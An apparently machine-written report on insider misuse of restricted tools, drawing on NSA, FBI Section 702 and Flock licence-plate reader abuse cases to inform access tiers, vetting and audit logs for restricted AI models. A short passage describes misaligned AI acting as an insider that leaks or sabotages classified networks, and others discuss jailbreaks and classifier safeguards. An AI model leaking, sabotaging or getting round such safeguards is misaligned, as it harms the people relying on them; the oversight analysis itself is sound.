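# Insider misuse of restricted capabilities: the record from surveillance tools and what it implies for frontier AI models

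## What insider misuse is, and which AI capabilities are restricted

Insider misuse is the use of legitimate access for an illegitimate purpose. Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta, searched a licence-plate database roughly 600 times for the cars of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). He had a valid login to the database, which belongs to Flock, a company that runs roadside cameras for thousands of American communities. He died before his trial for stalking and misuse of the system.

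AI companies now have a version of the same problem. Some of their models are good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws, or at helping with laboratory biology, that the companies restrict those functions to approved users. Like the police chief, those users and the companies' own staff have access to something dangerous, and other people have to trust them not to misuse it.

### The terms

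An insider is a person who got access to a system from someone entitled to give it. Insiders can be employees, contractors, vendors, investors or officials. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses a slightly broader definition that includes anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, such as a repair person with a badge.

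Privileged access is access beyond what a system's ordinary users get, such as administrator rights, raw data, or an AI model with its refusals lifted. A restricted capability is a tool or model function that its owner offers only to approved users because of the harm it could do. The two often go together, but not always. A police officer with a Flock login can use a restricted capability, but that access isn't privileged, because Flock has about 140,000 active users. The agency leader who decides which officers get logins does have privileged access.

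Insider misuse is the use of granted access for a purpose other than the one the owner granted it for. The purpose therefore has to be on record in a law, a contract, a policy or an approval form. For example, police departments that sign up with Flock agree in their contracts to use it solely for "bona fide investigations" of crime.

This differs from the official American definitions, which mostly concern damage to the employer. CISA describes insider threat as the potential for insiders to use their access or understanding of an organisation to harm it. The police chief's searches harmed a woman and a girl who had nothing to do with his department, so CISA's wording covers them only if it is stretched, perhaps to include damage to the department's mission. Misuse of a powerful tool usually harms somebody outside the institution, which may not notice that anything is wrong.

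### What insider misuse is not

Theft by outsiders is a separate problem, because a hacker with a stolen password never had permission to use the system. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AI companies on the risks of their unreleased models, excludes outsiders unless they work with someone inside. Its reason is that stealing an unreleased model is probably no easier than stealing a released one. Its category of insider threat does include theft by employees, along with misuse of a model and malicious changes to it. The guide calls this theft exfiltration, which means copying out the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Exfiltration differs from misuse in practice because once the weights are gone, the company can no longer log what anyone does with them or cut anyone off.

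Jailbreaking means getting a public model to give answers that its developer has trained or filtered it to withhold. A jailbreaker has ordinary access and no permission for the blocked function. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public in June 2026, it reported that outside bounty hunters had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. An approved user of the unfiltered version doesn't need a jailbreak. The distinction is slightly less clear inside a company, where models may also refuse staff requests. Delaney and colleagues want developers to test whether their models refuse clearly harmful instructions even from authorised employees.

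Leaking is closer to insider misuse, because leakers usually are insiders. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), and Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, both had authorised access to the classified material they leaked. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists both among its examples. But a leaker gives information to people who should not have it, whereas someone who misuses a capability uses it against a target, and can do so without disclosing anything. One act can be both, as when an officer looks up a car for a friend and passes on the result.

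Pistillo and colleagues extend the term "insider" further, to AI systems themselves. They argue that a model with access to classified networks could leak or sabotage much as a person could. Delaney and colleagues treat "autonomous AI misbehavior" as separate from insider threats. That separation makes sense when studying what people do with access, since vetting and fear of punishment work on people and have no obvious equivalent for software.

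### Hard cases

A contractor who lends a login to a friend is an insider misusing access, because the owner gave that access for the contractor's own work. CISA classes a similar act, letting someone "piggyback" through a secure entrance, as negligence. The friend is an outsider with inside help, and if the two planned it together, CISA would call it a collusive threat. Such cases are hard to investigate because the log contains only the contractor's name.

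With AI models, a whole company may improperly share its access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which opens hacking functions to approved security professionals, by default lets a firm use them only for its own security work. Work for customers needs separate approval. A firm that quietly built its access into a product would be sharing that access on a commercial scale, which Anthropic treats as grounds for removal.

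An investor with a demonstration account is also an insider, because the company provided the account. The account is for seeing how the product works, so using it to look up a business rival or a daughter's boyfriend is misuse. But companies hand out such accounts informally, and if nobody wrote down the purpose, the investor can say, perhaps sincerely, that the account was meant for trying the product on someone familiar.

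Insider misuse also includes searches made to practise or learn. The inspector general of the NSA (2013), the American signals-intelligence agency, described two such cases in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley. In the first, a serviceman queried six e-mail addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on the day he gained access to the agency's collection system. He testified that he had wanted to practise, that the queries returned nothing and that he had read no American's e-mail. The military still reduced his grade and halved his pay for two months. In the second, a serviceman queried a country's telephone numbers to help himself learn its language. He seems to have wished nobody any harm, but the inspector general still listed the case as intentional misuse. That seems right, because if good intentions or an empty result were a defence, nearly every search could be defended, and people's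 privacy would depend on what each analyst chose to do.

The hardest case is a minister who orders a lawful-looking wiretap on a political rival. The order bears the correct signature, the technician who carries it out does nothing wrong, and the log shows an authorised interception. A definition based on broken rules may not cover this case when the minister controls the rules or their interpretation. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American industry group, uses such a definition, which refers to acts "in contravention of law" (INSA, 2015). A definition based on purpose works better, because the law gives ministers wiretaps to fight crime and protect the state, and watching a rival does neither. Misuse ordered from above is therefore still insider misuse. Nobody inside the system is in a position to object, so it usually takes a court, a parliament or a journalist outside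 it to find the misuse. A police chief who misuses his own department's tools presents a lesser form of the same problem. Steffman's former girlfriend asked the Post, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?"

### Which AI capabilities are restricted

Hacking is the clearest example of a restricted capability. In April 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview outside the company only to a limited group of organisations that secure important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Since June it has sold one underlying model under two names, Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved users. Fable runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. At its June launch, a weaker model answered any request they detected. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks.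 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the latest pair, which works the same way. The restriction is therefore a setting, and whoever can change it controls the capability. OpenAI similarly limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders in April, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

Biology has been harder to restrict because useful and dangerous work overlap so much. In Anthropic's example, its Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell assembly of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapies. They did this better than specialised protein models, without any training on the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 at first passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August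 Anthropic had cut those blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Biomedical organisations can apply for the unblocked version.

A helpful-only model goes further than either, since it lacks the trained refusals. Companies keep such versions to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much AI help improved people's virology protocols. By contrast, the biology safeguards still apply to a hacker-for-hire with approved access to Mythos, and the program's rules still forbid uses such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

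Models that a company has not yet released are also restricted, because only its own staff can use them. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Such models are often the most capable a company has, and they may have had little outside testing.

### Who holds them

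The main insiders are employees, who have access to unreleased and helpful-only model versions as well as everything customers get, and sometimes to the weights. Contractors may have some of the same access. It is unclear how many people this includes. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators, in confidence, roughly how many employees and contractors hold each level of access and how many can use versions with reduced filters. They acknowledge that their advice on insider threats goes beyond current industry practice.

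Partner firms are the fastest-growing group. Project Glasswing had roughly 50 partners in April, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. Anthropic did not hire these partners' employees. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that security professionals more generally have been able to apply for access since October, and that individuals, such as freelance bug hunters, can apply for the lowest level.

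Outside testers, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, get early or unusual access to find faults before release. Governments also use restricted models themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access to Mythos. Pistillo and colleagues write that the NSA reportedly uses limited-release models, mainly to scan for exploitable weaknesses. This matters for the minister's case above because a government that has a capability also writes many of the rules for using it.

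### The three safeguards

An access tier determines which capabilities a user may use. Anthropic's program for security work has three. Defense Access covers jobs like analysing malware. Red Team Access is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission, and allows up to 75 users per organisation. Specialized Access is for testing things like power grids and interbank payment systems, and allows up to 25 users per organisation. Tiers are meant to keep people away from functions their work does not require, which reduces the number of people who could misuse those functions and limits the harm most of them could do. Tiers do little to stop someone with the appropriate access from using it on the wrong target.

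Vetting means checking a person or organisation before access begins and repeatedly while it lasts. It is meant to keep out impostors and people with a visible reason to do harm, and to catch people who develop such a reason later. Anthropic's program requires individuals to show government photo identification. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must also attest that it carries out background checks, so the customer does part of the vetting. But many misusers have nothing in their past for these checks to find; Steffman, for example, had worked in law enforcement for about 20 years.

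An audit log is a record of who used a system, when, on what and for what stated reason. It lets reviewers find misuse afterwards and may deter people who believe someone reads it, but it doesn't block misuse by itself. The NSA's reviewers discovered the serviceman's practice queries within four days, whereas the police chief's searches on Flock went on for about 13 months even though the system recorded them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days in most cases, with an exemption for some approved organisations. It also logs every time a human looks at the stored data, which is sensible because the people who review the records are insiders too.

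### Why surveillance is the usual comparison

Very little is known about how approved users behave with restricted AI models, partly because Anthropic's schemes began only in April 2026. Surveillance tools offer a much longer record, since governments have restricted the strongest of them for decades. They also present a similar problem, because a search for a suspect and a search for an ex-wife look alike, much as an authorised break-in test and a real attack can look alike to an AI company. Many surveillance systems log their users, which helps investigators check suspected misuse. The NSA's inspector general counted 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse between 2003 and 2013. The Post found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged or accused of misusing licence-plate readers. The Institute for Justice (2026), a civil-liberties law firm, has identified well over 100 incidents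 of abuse of those readers, a broader category that includes wrongful stops. None of these figures is a rate, and the institute warns that its list may be a small part of the whole because officers rarely enter a specific reason when they search.

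## Inspector-general files and court oversight: misuse inside intelligence agencies

Most of the people in the NSA's 12 cases of intentional misuse were spying on a lover or a spouse. FBI staff, by contrast, ran tens of thousands of improper searches of a related store of data, and government reviewers attributed many of them to confusion about the rules or to the way the software worked. Inspectors general and a special court have documented these events in enough detail to compare the safeguards meant to prevent them.

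### The twelve cases at the NSA

Senator Grassley asked the NSA about wilful misuse in August 2013, soon after Edward Snowden's disclosures. George Ellard, then the agency's inspector general, described the 12 cases in his reply that September. NSA staff can query, which means searching communications the agency already holds. They can also task a phone number, which makes the system start collecting its calls, much like a wiretap. The table follows the inspector general's account of each case.

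| Case | Posting | What the person did | How it came to light | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Civilian, abroad | Queried his own home number and his girlfriend's | Own admission before a polygraph | About 7 years | Justice Department declined to prosecute; retired before discipline |
| 2 | Civilian, abroad | Tasked his girlfriend's number for about a month | Own admission at a polygraph and interview | About 2 years | Retired before the investigation ended |
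| 3 | Civilian, abroad | Tasked a number from her husband's phone and collected his calls | Own admission on returning from abroad | Under a year | Resigned before dismissal |
| 4 | Civilian, abroad | Tasked nine women's numbers and listened to calls | A victim's suspicion, which a colleague reported | Up to 5 years | Suspended without pay; resigned |
| 5 | Civilian, abroad | Targeted three foreign women | Not stated | Not stated | Resigned before discipline |
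| 6 | Civilian, abroad | Accessed the communications of two foreigners | Polygraph | Not stated | Reprimand, 10 days' unpaid suspension, lost promotion |
| 7 | Civilian, abroad | Tasked her boyfriend's number and those of other foreigners | Own admission during another inquiry | Under a year | Resigned before discipline |
| 8 | Military, US | Queried a former girlfriend's six e-mail addresses | Audit | 4 days | Lower grade, half pay for two months, extra duty |
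| 9 | Civilian, US | Queried his girlfriend, a language teacher and his own name | NSA oversight and compliance office | Up to about a year | Resigned before dismissal |
| 10 | Civilian, US | Searched for information on a target's relative in the US | Audit | Under a year | Written reprimand |
| 11 | Military, abroad | Queried his wife's communications | Audit | Under a year | Lower rank, half pay for two months, lost clearance |
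| 12 | Military, abroad | Queried a country's phone numbers to learn its language | Audit | Under a year | Access suspended |

### How the cases came to light

Audits of search logs caught four of the 12 people, and the NSA's oversight and compliance office reported a fifth. Five more cases came out through the offender's own admission, counting one in which Ellard mentions only a polygraph. A victim's suspicion exposed one man. Ellard did not explain how the remaining case came to light.

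The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, attributed only two cases to an audit or other internal check and five to admissions, and wrote that the letter did not describe the origins of the rest. It did not explain its method. The two cases are probably 11 and 12, where Ellard used the same sentence about a review of audit logs. He also credited audits in cases 8 and 10, in different words, so four is the better count. The Center also put too many cases in the undescribed group, since its own article retells the complaint that exposed the man in case 4.

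The four people whom audits caught had all run queries. In the cases where Ellard describes someone tasking a number, which is more serious, an admission or a complaint exposed the misuse. The man in case 4 listened to women's calls for about five years. One of the women, who worked for the American government, came to suspect him and told another government employee, who reported it. Most targets of foreign surveillance have no such contact, and few would notice anything to complain about.

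Ellard also did not credit an audit with catching any of the seven civilians posted abroad. He gave no reason, but his letter supports several. Emptywheel's *Half the LOVEINT Violations Committed by Non-NSA Employees* (2013) pointed out that six of the 12 people seem to have belonged to other agencies or services. (LOVEINT is a play on SIGINT, or signals intelligence.) Ellard's references to "the appropriate" inspector general or to the employee's own agency suggest that five of the seven civilians abroad were among them, and NSA auditors may have watched such people less closely. The audits may also simply have improved, since five of the seven had stopped by 2004 and the earliest audit discovery in the letter dates from 2005. But the woman in case 7 tasked her boyfriend's number in 2011, when audits had been catching people for years, and her misuse came to light only through an unrelated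 inquiry.

Three of the cases came to light through polygraphs. Many scientists distrust the machines, but here they seem to have worked mainly by giving people an occasion to confess. Intelligence staff are periodically reinvestigated to keep their clearances, and the man in case 1 reported himself before his next test began. He had looked up his girlfriend in 2004 but did not confess until 2011, and an analyst who left the agency in between, or who kept quiet, would not appear in the letter. Still, continuing to vet people after they got access revealed misuse that the logs apparently had not.

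### What happened to the people

Seven of the nine civilians resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. The other two received written reprimands, and the one in case 6 was also suspended and lost a promotion. The three servicemen could not leave first. Commanders punished two of them under Article 15 of the military code, which allows penalties without a court martial, and the third lost his access.

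Agencies referred six of the 12 cases to the Justice Department as possible crimes, such as illegal interception. Ellard recorded only one decision by the department, which was not to prosecute case 1. In two other cases he could not tell from the files whether anyone had made a referral. Emptywheel wrote that the department had never prosecuted any of the 12. Grassley asked Attorney General Eric Holder what had become of the referrals, and in January 2014 Holder promised an answer soon. More than a year later Grassley was still writing to ask for it, according to Techdirt's *DOJ Still Won't Admit If It Took Any Action Against NSA Analysts*. An analyst who knew this record would have expected misuse to end their career but would have had little reason to fear prison.

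### What the twelve cases leave out

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, tried to reassure senators by telling them to "focus on facts" and saying there had been only 12 wilful violations in ten years, as CBS News' *NSA employees spied on significant others* reported. That figure counts only people who were caught. The Center for Public Integrity said so low a total could mean either that NSA staff are extraordinarily disciplined or that the audits are poor at catching misuse. The way the 12 were discovered somewhat supports the second explanation. If five of them were discovered because they talked, others probably kept silent. Ellard also gave no figure for how many people had access or how many searches they ran. He had two more investigations open and a further allegation under review.

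The word "intentional" also narrows the count. The NSA's internal reports have a category called "due diligence" violations, in which an analyst breaks a rule they know. Emptywheel put these at about 9% of all recorded violations, and up to 20% in some categories, and regarded them as wilful. That goes somewhat too far, since an analyst who skips a required check may be lazy and have no private purpose. But Ellard's letter leaves out this group, which is presumably much larger than the 12 cases it counts.

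In December 2014 the NSA released 12 years of heavily redacted reports to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board, after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) requested them under freedom-of-information law. The Intercept found that many of the incidents looked like human error, such as analysts accidentally targeting their own communications. One employee, who may be the woman in case 3, had gone through her husband's phone directory for numbers to target.

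Jameel Jaffer of the ACLU was less worried at the time about wilful violations than about "what the law itself allows". The FBI's searches illustrate his concern, since for years the bureau's own software steered agents into Americans' communications.

### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress enacted in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad by compelling American service providers to help, without a court order for each person. The collection includes those foreigners' communications with Americans. The FBI holds only part of it, covering about 3% of the targets in 2025 according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI (2026). FBI staff may search that part for an American's name or phone number only if they are looking for foreign intelligence, have specific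 facts suggesting that the search will find some, and word the search narrowly. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of 11 federal judges, approves these rules each year. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check the searches and report violations to the court.

The fullest account of what went wrong is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered. The reviewing lawyers noticed improper searches rising from about 2016. Many came from batch jobs, which let an agent search a long list of names on a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practice broke both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches. It noted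 that the FBI, unlike the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center, did not require staff to write down why they were searching for an American.

In 2019 the FBI added a box where staff gave their reason for a search, with a menu of preset answers, but violations continued. In 2020 and 2021, staff searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court called the FBI's reading of the rules "unreasonably lenient" and doubted that picking from a menu counted as giving a reason. About 9.4% of the 2021 searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed failed the legal test.

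The software made this worse. An FBI agent looking up a name could search many databases at once, and the search included Section 702 data unless the agent opted out. The designers chose this default to lower the risk of missing a threat, but it led many agents to search the warrantless collection without knowing it.

At the direction of Justice Department leaders, the FBI reversed this setting in its two search systems in June and August 2021, so that searches left out Section 702 data unless the agent chose to include it. The bureau tightened other rules around the same time and in later years. The table lists these changes alongside the number of searches on Americans. The FBI counts unique search terms, so repeating a search does not raise the total.

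| Year to November | Search terms used on Americans | Changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | None of those described here |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data only by active choice; lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more; reasons in the agent's own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches on politicians, journalists and similar people |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated carelessness; reasons required before the search; approval for every batch |
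| 2024 | 5,518 | New law: prior approval for every search on an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | A filter that had run unrecorded searches rebuilt |

The 2021 figure overstates the normal level, because one investigation into foreign hacking of American infrastructure accounted for most of that year's rise. The drop from 2020 to 2022 is still 86%. The court compared three months after the reversal with three months from earlier in 2021 and called the new setting the "only apparent explanation" for the fall, though the approval rule for large batches had started the same summer. The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal test also dropped, to 3.1% in 2022 and later to under 1%.

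FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA Section 702 rose 35% in 2025, according to an FBI letter to Congress reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives the same totals. The volume remains 94% below that of 2022.

### Carelessness and intent

Very little in the FBI record resembles the NSA cases. The Justice Department's lawyers attributed many of the early violations to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the legal test, and the FBI's own lawyers contributed to the confusion. *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022), by the privacy group EPIC, describes a 2022 inspector-general report which found that the two groups of lawyers had often disagreed over what the law required. An agent who follows a lenient office reading of the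 law is hardly defying the rules. An agent who didn't know that a search covered Section 702 data had no purpose in searching that data, so the search was not insider misuse.

The search on 19,000 campaign donors is harder to classify as a mistake or deliberate misuse. The inspector general recorded that it failed the legal standard because the searcher lacked specific facts pointing to foreign intelligence. The search was therefore unlawful, but the finding doesn't establish whether somebody at the FBI misread the standard or was curious about one politician's supporters.

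Since June 2023 the FBI has had a procedure for distinguishing negligent searches from deliberate misuse. Its lawyers investigate each improper search and let the employee explain. A first finding of negligence suspends the person's access until they retrain, and a third can end it. Suspected intent or recklessness goes to the Inspection Division, which investigates misconduct. By November 2024 the bureau had decided more than 800 matters and found negligence in six. It had sent one person to the Inspection Division. That employee had run searches on members of media organisations without the required approval and had marked the searches as not sensitive.

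One of the six findings of negligence seems too lenient. The employee deliberately labelled a search on an American as a search on a foreigner to read the results without typing a reason. The search itself met the legal test, which probably explains the finding. But a reviewer who judges only whether a search was justified will miss some people who are learning how to avoid review.

### Results under the 2024 law

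The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 turned several of these measures into law and added more. An FBI supervisor or lawyer must now first approve each search on an American, except where life is at risk, and in practice the FBI has let only lawyers do so. The act also ordered the Justice Department to audit every such search within 180 days and banned most searches that look only for evidence of crime.

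In the first year, the department's lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches and found 127 that broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Of the 127, 68 failed the legal test itself. Typing errors caused 37 of those failures, agents had not narrowed the search as they should have in 13, and agents lacked enough facts to justify the search in 18. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that widespread improper searching appeared to have stopped. It cautioned that it had relied on the department's legal judgements without re-examining individual searches, and that one year was too short to call the problem solved.

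The rules are weaker at the top of the bureau. The deputy director personally approves searches on politicians, candidates and journalists. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, refused a few, but the FBI keeps no record of refused requests. The inspector general asked it to start one and suggested using a spreadsheet. The FBI declined, saying this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The law also forbids political appointees from taking part in these approvals. The FBI considers only its director a political appointee, so the ban did not cover Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025 from outside the career service. He declined to be interviewed. The inspector general found no breach of the ban, but because the FBI doesn't record refusals, its records can't show whether a deputy director treats requests about one party's politicians differently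 from requests about the other's.

### The law in 2026

The 2024 act renewed Section 702 for only two years, after which Congress extended it by ten days. Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Keep Pushing*, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that lawmakers from both parties were holding out for a warrant requirement on the FBI's access. On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the authority expired the next day. McKinney (2026) celebrated the lapse for the same group in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*.

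The lapse did not stop the collection. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explained for NPR that the court authorises the collection a year at a time and the law lets each authorisation remain in force until it expires. On 20 November, Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress took over.

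The FBI's search rules are part of the procedures that the court approves, so they should last at least as long as the collection. The duty to audit every search on an American is less secure, because the 2024 act set it to end by 20 April 2026. The inspector general urged the Justice Department to continue the audits after the duty ends, partly because the FBI's own audit office could not take them over. That office's national-security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies.

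### Default settings and later audits

Changing a default setting did more to cut the FBI's improper searches than years of training and criticism from the court. It worked because most of the agents did not want to search the data in the first place. It would not have stopped the people in Ellard's letter, because an analyst who deliberately searches for a former girlfriend's e-mail address would also select the database needed to find it.

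A technical block can stop a deliberate search if the system can recognise a forbidden target. In case 1, the NSA's system blocked the man's search of his home number because it was American, but allowed him to see the records for his girlfriend, a foreigner. No setting could have identified her as his girlfriend. Written reasons and prior approval go somewhat further, because they oblige someone with a private motive to lie to a colleague and leave the lie on file. The FBI had to close a loophole in its requirement for written reasons, because until September 2023 its staff gave the reason after running the search, and some had found ways to read the results without giving one.

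Catching a deliberate searcher therefore falls largely to audits, which do it better than self-reporting. In the year after the 2024 law, three FBI field offices voluntarily reported four improper searches on Americans, while the Justice Department's review found 127. Offices that expect a full review may feel less need to report, but the gap is wide. The FBI still relies on staff to report their own breaches of its rules for assessments, an early stage of inquiry. According to GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, the FBI thinks this probably undercounts breaches but has not looked into whether other tools would do better.

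An audit covers only what the system records. In August 2024, Justice Department lawyers, who sometimes watch FBI staff use the system because they have no access to it, became concerned about a filter that listed the people in contact with a target. Each use of the filter amounted to a new search, but the system had never logged these searches. The lawyers thought most had probably been proper but couldn't check without records. They had the FBI switch the filter off until it was rebuilt. The full audit can also miss mislabeled searches, because it covers only those that agents mark as concerning Americans. When the lawyers examined 10,667 searches marked as foreign, they found 64 that concerned Americans. Most of these were probably mistakes, but an agent could use the same label to hide deliberate misuse.

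Defaults and audits also depend on each other. In 2024 the department could check every search on an American because there were only about 9,000. In 2021 there were nearly three million, so it could only check samples. An agency that wants every search reviewed first has to stop its software from running searches that nobody intended.

The fall in searches may mean that agents skipped some they should have made. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that they feared missing a threat, and some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail". None of the interviewed staff who run searches said they had held back themselves, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has analysed why the number of searches kept falling after 2021.

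## Prosecutions, press counts and public search logs: police use of licence-plate readers

No national court or inspector general oversees how American police officers search licence-plate databases. Congress has passed no law on the subject, and many of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies write their own rules. Evidence of misuse comes from criminal charges, newspapers, a law firm's list, and search logs that members of the public obtained and read.

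### How the system works

Flock's roadside cameras photograph every car that passes. Software reads the plate, notes features such as the colour, make or a roof rack, and stores the image with the time and place. The company has more than 120,000 cameras, which record about 20 billion scans a month. Officers can search by plate or by description. They can also put a car on a "hot list", which alerts them whenever a camera detects it.

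The police agency that pays for a camera owns its data and chooses whom to share it with. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Flock Safety's chief executive, Garrett Langley, explained that an agency can share with one neighbour, every force within a certain distance, or its whole state. It can also join National Lookup, which lets an officer search for one complete plate across the cameras of every other member. Flock has switched National Lookup off in states such as California that forbid sharing across state lines.

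Officers with a login can search for a car without a warrant by typing in its plate and giving a reason. They then see where and when cameras recorded it. Since July 2025, Flock has given agencies the option of requiring officers to enter a criminal case number too.

Every search leaves an entry in the agency's own log, with the officer's name, the plate, the time and the stated reason. Flock also copies an entry into the log of every other agency whose cameras the search covered. One search by Houston police in October 2024 covered 5,888 camera networks. A police chief controls his own department's log but not those copies.

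Officers misused police databases long before these cameras existed. The Marshall Project (2026), a newsroom that covers criminal justice, cites an Associated Press investigation from about a decade ago that found hundreds of cases of officers looking up romantic partners, neighbours, journalists or business associates. A plate reader is more useful to a stalker than most older databases because it shows where someone's car was this morning, not just where it is registered.

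### The two counts

The Washington Post based its August 2026 count of at least 50 officers on court documents, internal police reports and interviews with seven alleged victims. In 26 of the cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer had spied on a partner, an ex, an ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet. In the others, the authorities did not specify the target. Flock's system was involved in 46 cases and competing products in the rest. About a week later the newspaper had confirmed more than a dozen further cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026).

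The Institute for Justice collects its cases from media reports and public records. It is not neutral, since its lawyers represent residents suing San Jose and Norfolk over plate readers, and it wants officers to need a warrant for each search. Its April article, *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (Ingraham, 2026), listed at least 14 officers. The institute has kept adding to the list, which had about 90 entries by November.

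The Institute for Justice also keeps a broader tally, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), where ALPR stands for automated licence-plate reader. It had more than 140 incidents when it opened on 12 August and 279 by early December. Not all of these are insider misuse. Some are camera errors, such as one that sent armed police to an innocent couple's home in Lexington, Kentucky, in the middle of the night. A few are disputed. The institute counts a Texas deputy's nationwide search for a woman who had reportedly had a medication abortion, and says the deputy ran it for her abusive partner. Flock says that her relatives had asked for help because they feared she was hurt, and that the sheriff confirmed this.

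The Post drew partly on the institute's work, so adding the two counts together would count many officers twice.

The institute reports that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the cases on its stalking list, and that most came to light after a victim went to the police, usually with a wider complaint about stalking. The individual entries now show a somewhat more mixed pattern. At least six attribute the discovery to an internal audit, five to a journalist's inquiry, and two to victims who looked up their own plates online. Most entries have no information on how the misuse was discovered.

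### Braselton, Lufkin, Indianapolis and Menasha

In July 2024 Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, texted his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, that he had used a Flock camera to look her up and would not "ever look again". Months later she checked her plate on a public website and found hundreds of searches, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. Anyone who read the log would have seen the pattern, but the people best placed to read it worked for Steffman. Bakely asked for a restraining order in August 2025. The judge refused because she could not prove that the abuse was continuing, but suggested she go to the sheriff, whose office passed the case to state investigators. They arrested Steffman that November.

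Another senior officer, the police chief of Creve Coeur, Illinois, resigned after allegedly using Flock to watch his ex-wife and telling other officers to track her. In Milwaukee, a detective who was investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock now faces charges of his own after a separate inquiry found that he had used it to follow someone.

*Police Officer Racks Up 100 Felony Counts Allegedly Using Flock Cameras* (King, 2026) reports that an officer in Lufkin, Texas, is accused of running over 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and her acquaintances. At 30 searches a day, that would take about 11 months. The department has since turned off all its Flock cameras. A deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces more than 400 charges over some 6,000 alleged searches, and prosecutors charged an investigator in Albany County, New York, over more than 4,000. If these figures are right, a rule that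 flagged any plate an officer had searched fifty times would have caught all three early.

Prosecutors in Indianapolis charged five officers in September 2026 over searches for ex-partners and others (Cassel, 2026, *Five Indianapolis police officers charged for misusing Flock cameras*). One of them allegedly used another officer's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, according to the institute's entry on him. A reviewer who noticed those searches in the log would have started with the wrong officer.

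In August 2026 Flock made multi-factor authentication compulsory. This should stop some account sharing, but not when a colleague is willing to help. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access. San Jose police fired an officer for allegedly tracking a victim of domestic violence for her abuser. Departments have also failed to revoke officers' access. An officer in Akron, Ohio, could still search Flock while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again while suspended over sexual assault allegations.

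In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer allegedly used Flock to check whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic. The criminal complaint says he admitted searching for her car and labelling the searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in public office. "Welfare" is an ordinary reason for a police search, so a supervisor who read only that field would have had no cause to question the searches. The case began when the woman complained to a different police department.

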